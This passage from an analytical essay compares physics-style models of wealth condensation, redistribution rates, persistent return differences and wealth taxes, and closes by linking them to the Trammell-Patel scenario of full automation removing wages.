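where total wealth determines the constant c. The outcome depends on ε, the ratio of average wealth to wealth on the top rung. If ε is small, there is too little wealth to fill the upper rungs, and most households crowd together near the bottom.

Frahm and Shepelyansky call this crowding condensation, but their condensate consists of poor households, so it is a different phenomenon from wealth condensation.

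With evenly spaced rungs, the model has one parameter and fits the United States only roughly. Frahm, Ermann and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Thermodynamic description of wealth inequality in the world*, let the gaps between rungs widen towards the top, which adds a second parameter. They set ε to match the Gini coefficient and choose the widening that brings the model's Lorenz curve closest to the data's. For American data from 2019, the fitted curve matches well but deviates visibly within the richest 1%. For Germany and France, the deviations reach 11% and 16% of the share of wealth held by the poorest 70%.

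The model fits poorly at the top because the US fit has an ε of 0.0105, which makes the highest wealth level only 95 times the average, while billionaires have more than a thousand times the average. The fitted curve gives the richest 0.1% about 8% of all wealth, roughly half their share in the Federal Reserve's accounts for 2026.

This ceiling also means that wealth is not condensed in the strict sense. Nobody can own more than 95 times the average wealth, so the richest person's share goes to zero as the population grows. Two models can therefore approximate nearly the same American Lorenz curve even though wealth is condensed in only one of them.

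Frahm and colleagues anticipate the objection that two adjustable parameters can fit almost any smooth curve. They reply that the close fit matters less than the physical explanation for why so many people are poor. But the evidence for that explanation is the fit itself and an analogy to systems such as light in optical fibres. Nobody has observed households moving between wealth levels in the way the theory requires. Rich households are also rare in the model by construction, because the gaps between wealth levels widen.

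The same curve also fits the GDP of countries, the value of companies on stock exchanges and bitcoin transactions, among other things. Frahm and colleagues take this as a sign of a universal law. *Thermodynamic statistics of given names in USA and France* (2026) applies the curve to the popularity of first names, which are neither traded nor redistributed through taxes. This range of uses suggests that the curve is flexible enough to describe many unequal distributions, whatever produced them.

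The objection applies to the affine wealth model too. Boghosian argues that luck plays a much larger role in wealth than people usually think, because the model is accurate even though it ignores talent and effort. That inference would be stronger if no other kind of model could fit the data. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, argue that this literature needs more explicit economic structure to explain more.

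The rival models also imply different policies. In the affine wealth model, redistribution has to exceed the advantage of the rich, so the required rate can be calculated once the volatility is known. Frahm and Shepelyansky recommend heavy taxes at the top to shorten the ladder, but their model has no yearly rates from which to calculate the size of those taxes. It also has no wages, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if they disappeared. If AI multiplied the largest fortunes faster than average wealth, ε would fall and more households would be on the bottom rungs, but the model does not generate that faster growth, so it would have to be assumed.

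## Measuring redistribution from a century of US wealth shares

The fits in the previous section assume that American wealth has settled into its long-run distribution. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, dropped that assumption and estimated the redistribution rate φ from yearly changes in US wealth shares between 1917 and 2012. Their smoothed estimate peaked at about 2% of wealth a year and has been negative since the mid-1980s. In their model, a negative rate means that wealth is moving toward condensation, which may take centuries.

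φ covers wages, among other flows, so the estimate is a starting point for working out what would happen without them. But the estimate's sign depends on how much luck differs between owners, a figure that Berman and colleagues took from a stock index.

### Positive, zero and negative redistribution

The model, called reallocating geometric Brownian motion, is Bouchaud and Mézard's equation for an economy in which everyone trades with everyone else. The new feature is that φ, the rate at which people pay into the common pool, can be negative.

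Relative wealth settles into a stable distribution when φ is positive, as before, but when φ is zero it spreads out without limit until one person holds practically everything.

A negative φ reverses the payments, so everyone pays the same amount into the pool and receives money from it in proportion to their wealth. Suppose φ is −1% and average wealth is $500,000. Everyone then pays $5,000 a year. Someone with $5 million gets back $50,000, a net gain of 0.9% of their wealth. Someone with $50,000 gets back $500, a net loss of 9%, and with average luck will be in debt after about ten years. From then on the debt keeps growing, and the wealth distribution never stabilizes.

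Berman and colleagues compare a negative φ to the collection of rents. Everybody pays for housing, groceries and a phone, and the profits go to the owners of the houses, supermarkets and networks. Wages move money the other way, as do taxes that fund welfare. Public spending could move it either way, since rich people may benefit most from courts that protect property. φ is the net effect of all these flows.

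The negative result surprised the researchers. In *Wealth*, Peters recalls that the group had thought the rate was about 5% a year, and first noticed the problem when some of the simulated people had negative wealth. They looked for a bug and found none.

Stojkoski and Karbevski (2022) show in *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* that with a negative rate, average wealth grows smoothly for a long time. Eventually, a few enormous fortunes and debts dominate the total, and the average swings irregularly between positive and negative values. Wealth shares and Gini coefficients are then no longer meaningful, because calculating them requires dividing by a positive average.

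Under their equations, if 130 million households started out equal and volatility was 16%, that point would come after about 730 years with φ at zero and about 435 years with φ at −1%. Until then, the top shares keep rising, and they can exceed 100% because other people's debts are subtracted from the total.

Events that wipe out fortunes can prevent this outcome. *The impact of stochastic resetting on resource allocation* (2024) adds such events to the model and finds that they can stabilise the distribution even when φ is negative. If each event returns a family to average wealth, the Pareto exponent stays above 1 as long as the events occur at a rate above |φ|. At a φ of −1%, each family would have to go through such an event more than once a century on average.

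### How the rate is estimated

The method needs three inputs. The first is the growth rate of average wealth, which Berman and colleagues put at 2.1% a year, although growth shared by everyone does not affect relative wealth. The second is volatility, which they calculated from the daily movements of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, and converted to a yearly figure. It usually lies between 10% and 20% and averages 16%. The third is the wealth shares, which come from Saez and Zucman (2015), *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*.

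The simulation starts with a million people, whose wealth is distributed so that the richest 10% hold the same share as they did in the US in 1917. It then tries different values of φ for the following year and keeps the one that brings the simulated share closest to the real one, repeating this for every year up to 2012. Berman and colleagues averaged ten such runs, and did the same for five smaller groups, down to the richest 0.01%.

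The yearly estimates fluctuate widely, so a ten-year moving average is used to smooth them. The smoothed rate is negative during the stock market boom of the 1920s and positive during the New Deal, the social programmes of the 1930s. The later negative period appears in every group, and also when the rate is estimated by matching the Gini coefficient or the Lorenz curve.

The model reproduced the real wealth shares well when it was rerun with the smoothed rates. But a model with a free parameter for every year can follow almost any series of yearly shares, so the good match is weak evidence that the equation is right. A stricter test would be whether one value of φ per year could reproduce the shares of all six groups at once.

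In 2021 Berman and colleagues published a later version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis*. It reaches the same conclusions and cites wealth shares up to 2014. The ergodic hypothesis is the assumption that relative wealth quickly settles into a stable distribution. Schulte (2023), in *Unraveling the Ergodic Assumption*, applied the method to France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In preliminary results, none of the four has had a stable distribution to settle into since the 1980s.

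### A rough estimate up to 2026

No one seems to have published a US estimate with newer data, but the model allows a rough calculation. Luck raises the share of the richest 1%, because newly lucky people replace members of the group whose luck has run out. If wealth at the top follows a power law with exponent μ, this raises the group's share by (μ − 1)σ²/2 a year, in percentage terms. Redistribution lowers it by about φ a year. If the two cancel, the share is constant, which gives Bouchaud and Mézard's formula for the exponent. Otherwise,

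φ ≈ (μ − 1)σ²/2 − yearly growth rate of the top share

In the Federal Reserve's accounts, the share of the richest 1% rose from 22.8% in 1989 to 32.5% in 2026, or by 0.96% a year. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, analysed US wealth since 1962, and Blanchet found that the exponent at the top fell from about 2 in 1978 to about 1.5 in 2019. With an exponent of 1.5 throughout, the result depends on the assumed volatility:

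| Volatility σ | Effect of luck on the top 1%'s share, per year | Implied φ, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.25% | −0.7% |
| 16% | +0.64% | −0.3% |
| 20% | +1.00% | about 0 |
| 30% | +2.25% | +1.3% |
| 40% | +4.00% | +3.0% |

(A somewhat higher exponent in the earlier years would raise these rates a little, by about 0.1 points at a volatility of 16%.)

At the Dow's average volatility, φ is still negative. If we assumed instead that the distribution was already stable, an exponent of 1.5 would give a φ of +0.64%. The two estimates differ by the growth of the top share, which the second leaves out.

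The sign changes at a volatility (σ) of about 20%. Berman and colleagues report that fixing σ anywhere between 10% and 20% had little effect on their results, but the top shares rose faster in the series they were matching. The Dow is a poor guide to the right value of σ because only the volatility that differs between owners matters.

A negative φ therefore means only that inequality rose faster than the assumed amount of luck could explain. Either something was moving wealth towards the top, or there was more luck than assumed.

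### What else ends up in φ

Peters acknowledges that the model "wraps everything that's actually happening into this one parameter", including changes in asset prices. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the share of the richest 1% rose from 31.1% to 32.5%. The formula above gives a φ of almost −4% for that year, although the share rose mainly because stock prices went up and rich households owned most of the stocks. In this model, a boom in AI stocks looks the same as a tax on the poor that the government pays out to the rich.

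House prices push φ the other way. *Long-Term Trends in the Distribution of Wealth and Inheritance* finds that higher stock prices raise wealth inequality and higher house prices lower it, because housing is the main asset of the middle groups. Peters noted that the combined wealth of the poorest half of American households was roughly zero, as one would expect if a negative φ was driving many of them into debt. A steady negative rate should have pushed them further down, but since the estimates ended their share has recovered from under 1% after the housing crash to 2.3% in 2026, even as the share of the richest 1% reached a record. The effect of house prices may help explain this recovery.

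Saving also matters. Blanchet found that saving at the top contributed most to the rise in the top 1%'s share since the 1980s, followed by capital gains and then labour income. VoxEU's *Exploding wealth inequality in the United States* also points to widening gaps in income and saving rates. In *Wealth Distribution and Social Mobility in the US*, Benhabib, Bisin and Luo (2019) found that matching both the distribution of wealth and people's movement within it required unequal earnings, saving rates that differ with wealth, and random returns. Lasting gaps in average returns, the subject of the next section, would also lower φ.

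These explanations have different consequences for policy. If φ is negative because rich people save more, there is no transfer to the rich that policy could abolish. An equal payout financed by a wealth tax would still counteract the effect, because its impact on the top share doesn't depend on why that share is rising.

Peters also speculates that people with negative net worth can keep paying the rich only by borrowing more, and that they need falling interest rates to service growing debts out of stagnant incomes. US interest rates started to fall around 1980, shortly before φ turned negative. But they rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and the top 1%'s share kept climbing to its 2026 record, which counts against a close link.

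### Disputes over the wealth shares

For most of the century since 1917, nobody regularly surveyed the wealth of American households. Saez and Zucman instead estimated it from the income reported on tax returns, a method called capitalisation. If bonds pay 2% on average, they assume that someone who reports $20,000 of interest owns $1 million of bonds. They add estimates for assets that produce no taxable income.

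The method works well if rich and poor earn the same return on each type of asset. If the rich earn 4% on their bonds, the person in the example owns only $500,000, and the method estimates twice that. Saez and Zucman tested their approach on three sets of data that record both income and wealth, including the Survey of Consumer Finances, and found that it worked. Still, their results differ a lot from those based on the survey. Saez and Zucman estimate that the richest 0.1% held 22% of wealth in 2012, up from 7% in the late 1970s. The estimate based on the Federal Reserve's accounts is only about 15% even for 2026.

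This disagreement affects the size of φ more than its sign. A rise from 7% to 22% over 33 years is 3.5% a year. At a volatility of 16%, luck accounts for 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points of that, depending on the exponent, so φ would be between −2% and −3%. If the share had reached only 15% by 2012, φ would be between −1% and −2%. For φ to be zero, volatility would have to be about 31% in the first case and 25% in the second. Both are plausible for business owners but high for a typical rich household with a mixed portfolio.

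The series agree better on the direction of change. Saez and Zucman find that wealth became less concentrated from 1929 to 1978 and more concentrated afterwards. The survey-based figures and Blanchet's exponents also show the later increase.

### How slowly wealth adjusts

Berman and colleagues found that even at the peak rate of 2% a year, the distribution would take about 50 years to approach its stable state, which matches the theoretical relaxation time of 1/φ. It would take longer at the lower positive rates in their other estimates. Schulte often found relaxation times of more than a century for the European countries.

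Stojkoski (2022), in *Measures of physical mixing evaluate the economic mobility of the typical individual*, points out that the relaxation time is infinite when φ is zero or less. Some people still change places, and ordinary mobility statistics count those moves, but not everyone will eventually pass through every part of the distribution.

Cowell (2026) does not accept that wealth is always far from a stable state, and interprets the long-run evidence as periods of equilibrium interrupted by world events. The American record is hard to describe this way, since Saez and Zucman's series falls for about fifty years and then rises for more than thirty. Cowell's interpretation would fit better if a new equilibrium could form within a few years of each shock, but then the model's slow adjustment would be wrong, and so would the estimates of φ that depend on it.

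If the model is roughly right, an economy can cross the threshold for condensation decades before anyone notices much difference. On Berman and colleagues' estimates, the United States crossed it in the 1980s, and its Pareto exponent is still about 1.5. The next table shows the minimum time in which the richest 1% could go from 32.5% of all wealth to half of it. (The real times would be longer, because the effect of luck weakens as the exponent falls.)

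| Volatility σ | φ = 0 | φ = −1.3% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 67 years | 22 years |
| 30% | 19 years | 12 years |
| 40% | 11 years | 8 years |

The effect of volatility grows with its square. If AI made returns far more dispersed, for example because a few companies won entire markets and the rest failed, the change could take a decade or two instead of a lifetime.

Reversing the change would also be slow. Peters warns that a policy's effects become visible only after 30 to 50 years, when the people who chose it have left office and the reasons for it may no longer hold. If φ were raised to its historical peak of 2%, the top 1%'s share would take at least 26 years to return to its 1989 level, assuming a volatility of 16%. Schulte concludes that interventions must be large for people to see the results within their lifetime.

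### Taking wages out of the estimate

Since φ includes wages, losing them would lower φ by ℓ, the wages saved each year as a fraction of all wealth. With current American ratios, ℓ is about 0.95% if households save a tenth of their wages. At a volatility of 16%, φ would fall from −0.3% to about −1.3%, as shown in the right-hand column of the table above. If households save only a twentieth, φ would fall to −0.8%.

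Keeping the top 1%'s share constant would require a levy of 1.9% of all wealth a year, or about 11% of gross domestic product, with the proceeds paid out equally and saved in full. Of this, 0.96% would offset the share's present growth and 0.95% would replace the wages people save. The estimate does not depend on the disputed volatility, but it assumes that whatever raised the share between 1989 and 2026 continues at the same strength. The levy is three times the 0.64% needed at a labour share of zero by the economy in the worked example, which had no other forces pushing wealth towards the top.

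However, wages may matter less than this. Peters describes a version of the model that includes people's actual earnings as a separate term, so that φ covers only the remaining flows. Separating out earnings made φ more negative until about 2000, which means that earnings had been limiting inequality, but it made no difference after that. Peters attributes this to earnings having become so unequal that they no longer spread wealth. If this is still true, removing all earnings would barely change φ, and a levy of roughly 1% would be enough to hold the top share constant.

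That finding applies to an economy in which most households can pay their bills out of their wages. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, each household would have to draw a similar number of dollars a year from its wealth for necessities, much like the payments into the pool when φ is negative. In the earlier example, necessities cost $8,000 a year more than a household's wages, a shortfall equal to 2% of average wealth. That shortfall alone would lower φ by two percentage points, about twice as much as the loss of saved wages would.

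## When some owners always earn more: the 2026 model of persistent return differences

In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, everyone earns the same return on average. In a paper published in *Physical Review E* in 2026, Bernard and colleagues instead gave each owner a different fixed average return, with random variation each year. In this version, wealth condenses when the redistribution rate is below a critical value, which depends mainly on how far the best investor outperforms the average.

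At a volatility of 16%, a permanent lead of 5 percentage points a year requires redistributing about 3.7% of all wealth a year, and a lead of 2 points requires about 0.8%. The actual lead is much harder to estimate. Measured differences in returns are large, but some are due to luck and most fade.

### One permanent leader, without luck

In the simplest version nobody has any luck, so the wealth of owner i follows

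change in Wᵢ per year = mᵢ Wᵢ + φ (W̄ − Wᵢ)

where mᵢ is that owner's own average return and W̄ is average wealth. Let Σ₀ be the best investor's lead, meaning the difference between the highest mᵢ and the average one. If returns follow a bell curve in a very large population, almost everyone is close to the average compared with the person at the top.

Suppose the best investor holds a share c of all wealth. Their fortune grows at Σ₀ − φ a year, relative to what an average owner earns. Total wealth grows at cΣ₀ on the same scale, because redistribution only moves wealth around and the leader's share is the only part that earns more. The share stops changing when the two rates are equal, which gives

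c = 1 − φ/Σ₀

With a return lead of 5 percentage points a year and redistribution of 1% a year, the leader ends up with 80% of all wealth. At 5% redistribution the leader's share falls to zero, so without luck the critical redistribution rate φc equals the return lead Σ₀.

The oligarch's share in the yard-sale model, 1 − χ/ζ, has the same form. But the advantage in that model goes to whoever is rich, while in the 2026 model it belongs to one particular person, who would eventually become the richest even after starting out poor.

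### Adding luck

Luck slows the leader down. As in the yard-sale model, equal percentage gains and losses leave a fortune smaller. Volatility costs it σ²/2 a year in compound growth, or about 1.3% at a volatility of 16%. Average wealth escapes this loss, because among millions of people the very lucky make up for the rest. The leader therefore pulls away from the average only if the lead exceeds φ + σ²/2, and the critical rate falls to

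φc = Σ₀ − σ²/2, when σ² is below Σ₀

When luck is stronger than that, the best investor is no longer the likeliest person to be on top. Many more people have a slightly smaller lead, and one of them will probably have had an extraordinary run of luck. In a population of N, roughly N^(1 − (m/Σ₀)²) people have a lead of m. Near the critical rate, each of them has a chance of about N^(−μ) of holding a sizeable share of all wealth at a given moment, where μ = 1 + 2(φ − m)/σ² is the Pareto exponent for people with that lead. The product of the two is largest at m = Σ₀²/σ², and it vanishes in a large population only if φ exceeds

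φc = Σ₀²/(2σ²), when σ² is above Σ₀

With a lead of 2 points and a volatility of 16%, the people most likely to reach the top have a lead of about 1.6 points. There would be around 1,500 of them among 130 million households.

The model therefore has three phases. Above the critical rate, nobody holds a noticeable share of all wealth. Below it, if luck is weak, one person dominates for a very long time. If luck is strong, a few people still hold a large share at any moment, but others from a large pool of good investors keep replacing them.

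Bernard's thesis confirms both formulas for the critical rate but moves the line between the two condensed phases. The 2026 paper underestimated how much the leader's own fluctuations affect everyone else, so the leader changes under a wider range of conditions than the paper showed. Even where one person dominates, the lead occasionally passes to another of the few best investors.

The thesis also derives how the leader's share fluctuates. For a lead of 5 points, this gives:

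| Redistribution rate φ, per year | Leader's share without luck | Leader's average share at 16% volatility | Extra growth of total wealth at 16% volatility, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 66% | 2.7 points |
| 2% | 60% | 39% | 1.7 points |
| 3% | 40% | 16% | 0.7 points |
| 3.7% | 26% | 0 | 0 |

(The last column compares the economy with one in which everyone earns the average return.)

### What this means for wages

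Saved wages add to redistribution in this model as they do in the earlier ones, provided that they keep pace with average wealth. In the worked economy, where saved wages are 1.2% of all wealth a year at a labour share of 60%, preventing condensation takes the following levies, with equal payouts that people save in full:

| Best investor's lead | Critical rate, per year | Levy at a labour share of 60% | Levy at 10% | Levy at 0% |
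|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2% | none | none | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 0.8% | none | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 points | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 points | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

If some owners have a persistent return advantage of 2 percentage points, wealth starts to condense when the labour share falls below 39%. With an advantage of 5 points, today's labour share would already be too low to prevent it.

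The larger lead in returns, 5 percentage points, is not ruled out by the richest American's small share of wealth, because condensation is slow. Bill Gates had 0.09% of all wealth in 2016. Starting from that share, someone with a permanent 5-point lead would typically need about two centuries to reach 10%, even if saved wages were the only redistribution.

### How large the differences are

The best evidence comes from Norway, where tax authorities record what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses 12 years of these records for the whole population. People's average returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22.1%. Returns differed even within narrow classes of assets, so the gaps aren't only due to some people holding shares and others holding bank deposits. Richer people also earned higher returns.

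Debt inflates the 22.1% figure. A family with a $500,000 house and a $450,000 mortgage sees its net worth rise 20% when the house's price rises 2%. Returns on assets, before subtracting debts, vary much less. In an earlier version of the study, Fagereng and colleagues reported a gap of 5 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles in a given year. If returns followed a bell curve, that gap would mean a standard deviation of about 2 points.

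In the working paper, Fagereng and colleagues also attributed 60% of the explained variation in returns to a fixed individual component. Its share of all variation is smaller, because some variation remained unexplained. Below the 95th percentile of wealth, this component accounts for most of the link between wealth and returns. Above it, part of the link is compensation for taking more risk. The component is only mildly correlated between parents and children, which matters for a model in which each "owner" has to represent a family line over centuries.

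Lasting advantages in returns seem to depend on the market. Frøseth's *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) reviews studies that found little lasting outperformance among funds that buy listed shares, but clear evidence of it in venture capital and private business. Private AI companies, whose shares few people can buy, belong to the second kind of market. The cause could be skill, inside knowledge, access to deals or portfolio size, and the Norwegian data do not cleanly separate these.

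### Why the measured gaps can't be permanent

Using these figures in the model requires converting a standard deviation into the best investor's lead. Under a bell curve, the lead is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 3.7 among 1,000 people and 6.1 among 130 million. A lead of 5 points in a country the size of the United States implies a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

| Standard deviation of permanent returns | Lead among 1,000 people | Critical rate | Lead among 130 million | Critical rate |
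|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 points | 1.2 points | 0.3% | 2 points | 0.8% |
| 0.82 points | 3.0 points | 1.8% | 5 points | 3.7% |
| 2 points (Norwegian returns on assets) | 7 points | 6% | 12 points | 11% |
| 22.1 points (Norwegian returns on net worth) | 82 points | 81% | 135 points | 134% |

(The formula slightly overstates the lead. In the calculations of Bernard and colleagues for 10,000 people, the actual lead was 13% smaller. For 130 million, the difference is about 6%.)

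The lead grows slowly with population. Going from 130 million people to 8 billion would raise it from 5 points to 5.5. But it never stops growing, so if returns follow a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation, no redistribution rate is high enough for an infinite population. Bernard and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the standard deviation as the population grows, which keeps the lead constant.

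The rates in the bottom row are unrealistic. A rate of 134% would mean pooling everything people own more than once a year. An investor with a lead of 135 points would multiply an average fortune by about 700,000 in ten years, relative to everyone else's, which nobody has ever done.

The result is absurd partly because a 12-year average still contains luck. If everyone had the same expected return and a volatility of 16%, their 12-year averages would have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The calculation also extends the bell curve to about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond most of the data.

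The outcome is very different if returns have an upper limit. Bernard and colleagues show that whether wealth can condense then depends on how many people are near the limit. If average returns are spread evenly up to the limit, so many people are almost as good as the best that no one pulls ahead, and any positive redistribution rate prevents condensation. If the distribution of average returns is a semicircle, with fewer people near the limit, the critical rate without luck is half of the best investor's lead over the average, or 2.5% a year for a limit 5 points above the average. Neither result depends on the size of the population. Data on the very best investors would therefore be more informative than the standard deviation across everyone, but such people are few and their luck is hard to separate from their skill.

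### Gaps that fade

Most return differences probably shrink over time. Wossnig calibrates a simulation to studies of returns, using return differences with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a yearly persistence of 0.92. Someone who earns 10 points more than average this year can expect to earn 9.2 points more next year, and the expected gap halves after about eight years. Without policy intervention, the exponent is roughly 1.5 and the richest 1% hold about 24% of all wealth.

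If these gaps of 5 points were permanent, the best of 130 million investors would lead by 31 points, and preventing condensation would take redistribution of 29% a year. But with a persistence of 0.92, the gaps act more like extra luck. They add 0.05² × 1.92/0.08, or 0.06, to the long-run yearly variance of returns, as much as a volatility of 24% would.

With fading gaps of this size and 16% volatility, Bouchaud and Mézard's equation gives an exponent above 1 for any positive redistribution rate, so wealth never condenses in an infinite population. An exponent of 1.5 requires redistribution of about 2.8% a year, compared with 0.64% when luck alone causes the differences. Among 130 million households, the gradual crossover to condensation occurs at a redistribution rate of about 0.3% a year, compared with 0.07% under luck alone.

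The critical rate therefore depends much more on how long the gaps last than on how large they are. Bernard and colleagues note that return differences would have to last for a time proportional to ln N to move from the case of ordinary luck to that of permanent leads. This is because an average fortune needs about that long to grow to a sizeable share of the total. With a lead of 5 percentage points and 130 million households, this takes almost 400 years, even without luck or redistribution. Since this is longer than any investor's lifetime, a permanent lead would have to belong to something that can outlast its owners, such as a family firm, a foundation or a monopoly.

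### Why unequal returns speed up inequality

Even gaps in returns that are too short-lived to condense wealth can change its distribution quickly. Luck partly cancels from year to year, so the spread it causes grows with the square root of time, while the effect of a lasting lead grows in proportion to time. At a volatility of 16%, one standard deviation of luck changes a fortune by a factor of 2.2 over 25 years and by a factor of 5 over a century. A lead of 5 percentage points a year multiplies it by 3.5 over 25 years and by almost 150 over a century.

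As Arutkin and Vallée recount, Gabaix and co-authors showed in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016) that differences in returns can be essential for explaining how fast inequality has changed. Such differences could help explain the puzzling estimate in the previous section, a redistribution rate of about −0.3% for the United States since 1989, at a volatility of 16%. If the richest 1% earned 1 percentage point a year more than the average dollar of wealth, the estimate would be +0.7%. The negative rate may therefore reflect better returns at the top, in which case opening the best investments to more people would slow the rise in the top share.

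### Bankruptcies and inheritance

In *Partial Localization and Multifractality in Heterogeneous Population Growth with Resetting* (October 2026), Bernard, Del Vecchio Del Vecchio and colleagues replaced yearly luck with rare bankruptcies. Each owner keeps a fixed average return but goes bankrupt at random, at a rate r, and then starts again from a small fixed amount.

This rules out a permanent leader, because a bankrupt owner needs a time proportional to ln N to climb back, and in a large enough population another disaster almost always comes first. Wealth can still condense, with leaders drawn from a large pool of good investors who have so far escaped bankruptcy. A few people then own much of the economy, but they are not always the same people, which the October paper describes as a separation of concentration from persistence.

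Suppose the best investor has a lead of 5 points and each owner goes bankrupt once a century on average. The paper's formulas then give a critical rate of 2.5% a year, as long as an average owner's wealth grows by more than 1% a year. The leaders come from a pool of roughly 18,000 out of 130 million households. If owners go bankrupt twice a century on average, the critical rate is 1.9%. In an economy with neither luck nor bankruptcies it is 5%, so bankruptcies reduce the redistribution needed, but some is still necessary. Turnover among the leaders takes about as long as the time between an owner's bankruptcies, so "changing leaders" could mean one dynasty giving way to another after several generations.

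A milder version lets owners keep part of their wealth at each reset, which the October paper compares to an inheritance tax. Permanent dynasties can then reappear if the tax is too low. If returns follow a bell curve, this happens approximately when heirs keep more than a fraction exp(−√(Σ₀/r)) of the estate. With one death every 30 years (r = 1/30) and a lead of 5 points (Σ₀ = 0.05), only a tax above 71% rules out a permanent dynasty. With a lead of 2 points, the threshold is 54%.

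These thresholds assume that heirs inherit the full return advantage along with the money. The Norwegian finding that returns are only mildly correlated between generations suggests that they usually don't, in which case a much lower tax should be enough. The assumption fits better when a family has professional managers run its fortune or keeps control of a dominant company.

### Taxing returns or taxing wealth

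When returns differ, it matters whether the state taxes those returns or the wealth itself. Frøseth compares the two. Suppose two people own $1 million each and earn 2% and 10% a year. A 25% tax on returns leaves them with 1.5% and 7.5%, which narrows the gap from 8 points to 6. A tax of about 1.4% on year-end wealth raises the same revenue but leaves them with 0.6% and 8.4%, a gap of almost 8 points.

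A flat wealth tax by itself leaves relative wealth unchanged however much returns differ, just as it does in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. Frøseth argues that the tax alone shifts wealth towards people with high returns, but the equations don't support this. The shift appears when a wealth tax replaces a tax on returns, or when people respond to the wealth tax by investing differently.

A tax on returns lowers the critical rate directly when the lead is large. At a lead of 5 points and a volatility of 16%, a 25% tax with full refunds for losses cuts the lead to 3.75 points and the volatility to 12%, and the critical rate falls from 3.7% to 3.0% a year. With a lead of 2 points, the critical rate stays at 0.8%, because the tax also reduces the luck that helps to break up the largest fortunes. (If the state pays the revenue back in equal shares, that adds to redistribution in both cases.)

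### The cost in growth

In this model, redistribution slows growth because it moves wealth from people who earn high returns to people who earn average ones. Bernard shows that without luck, the economy's growth rate is the average of everyone's returns, weighted by their shares of wealth. Growth is highest when the best investor owns nearly everything and falls as wealth becomes more equal.

When one person dominates, each additional percentage point of redistribution lowers growth by almost exactly one point. With a lead of 5 points and a volatility of 16%, raising the redistribution rate from 1% to 3.7% ends the owner's dominance and removes the 2.7 points of extra growth that this owner provided. Beyond the critical rate, more redistribution reduces growth very little because hardly any extra growth remains.

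Taken literally, the model makes condensation attractive. In the version without luck, with a return lead of 5 percentage points and 1% redistribution, a typical household holds only a fifth of average wealth, but its wealth grows 4 percentage points a year faster than in an economy with equal wealth. After about 40 years it would be richer in absolute terms than in the equal economy, because the leader's growing fortune funds growing transfers.

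The argument depends on the leader earning the same extra return on any amount of money. That is hard to believe for someone who owns most of the economy, since the best opportunities are limited and few other investors would be left to outperform. The argument also assumes that high returns add to total output. If the leader earns them through monopoly prices or by buying assets cheaply from people who need cash, they come at other people's expense, and redistribution would reduce growth much less. Frøseth makes the related point that a wealth tax applies equally to a skilled entrepreneur and to someone who benefits from a badly functioning market.

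In the October paper's version with bankruptcies, the source of growth changes at the critical rate. When wealth is spread out, the economy grows only if the typical owner's return exceeds the bankruptcy rate, but when wealth is condensed, a few exceptional fortunes can make the economy grow even if the typical owner's wealth does not. Bankruptcies then reduce growth by an unexpectedly large amount. With a lead of 5 percentage points, a bankruptcy rate of 0.1% a year lowers growth by one percentage point in a very large population, because bankruptcies keep interrupting the longest runs of growth.

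### Can a wealth tax raise growth?

Redistribution can raise growth if nobody knows in advance which investments will do well. Bouchaud (2015), in *On growth-optimal tax rates and the issue of wealth inequalities*, modeled an economy with a private and a public sector. A wealth tax moves money from private owners to the government, which invests it and pays a fraction f of public wealth back to people each year. All private owners have the same average return, so the model has no persistent differences in returns.

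The best tax depends on which sector grows faster and on v, the combined volatility of the two sectors:

| Difference in growth | Wealth tax that maximises growth |
|---|---|
| Private sector faster by more than v²/2 | None |
| Private sector faster by less than v²/2 | Positive but small |
| Public sector moderately faster | High, around 25% a year if investment projects last four years |
| Public sector much faster | No upper limit |

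The second row is surprising because a tax raises growth even though it moves money into the slower sector. Bouchaud explains this as diversification over time. The public sector sometimes has an excellent project that needs money, and when the private sector does badly, it helps to have invested less there. The gains then return to private owners through the government's payments.

The effect is small for realistic numbers. Bouchaud suggests a private volatility of 10%, with a fifth of the variance common to all owners. If the public sector's volatility is also 10%, v is 11%, and the best tax is zero once the private sector grows more than 0.6 percentage points faster than the public sector. In a special case that Bouchaud solves exactly for small taxes, the best tax is f/4 and raises growth by the same amount. At a v of 11%, the best tax in this case is at most about 0.1% a year, and so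 is the gain in growth.

The tax would still reduce inequality, because it adds to redistribution in the formula for the Pareto exponent. Bouchaud warns that the results describe growth over several decades, during which the growth rates would change. He also warns that high taxes might discourage innovation. The paper doesn't settle whether one sector performs better than the other, and Bouchaud regards that as a question for data.

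Bernard looked for a similar optimum when some owners have a lasting advantage in returns and luck also plays a part. In simulations of finite populations where luck was strong and leaders kept changing, growth was highest at an intermediate redistribution rate. A small transfer lets people who are temporarily behind profit from their own lucky periods, while a large one takes too much capital from the best investors. When Bernard extrapolated the simulations to an infinite population, the optimum disappeared and growth fell steadily as redistribution rose, because almost all of each payment went to people with average returns. How the best rate depends on population size is still unknown, so the model can't yet be used to predict whether a small levy would raise or lower growth in a country of 130 million households.

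## The full-automation scenario of Trammell and Patel, and the replies

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that wages will become a negligible part of income once machines can do all work. They expect that without strong redistribution, almost everything would then belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. If only a handful of those heirs remained, this would be wealth condensation, though Trammell and Patel do not use the term.

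Several replies dispute that the labour share would fall to zero, but wealth can condense well before that point. In the earlier worked example, where people save a tenth of their wages, a lasting lead of 2 percentage points in returns is enough for condensation to begin at a labour share of 39%.

### Hammers and hands

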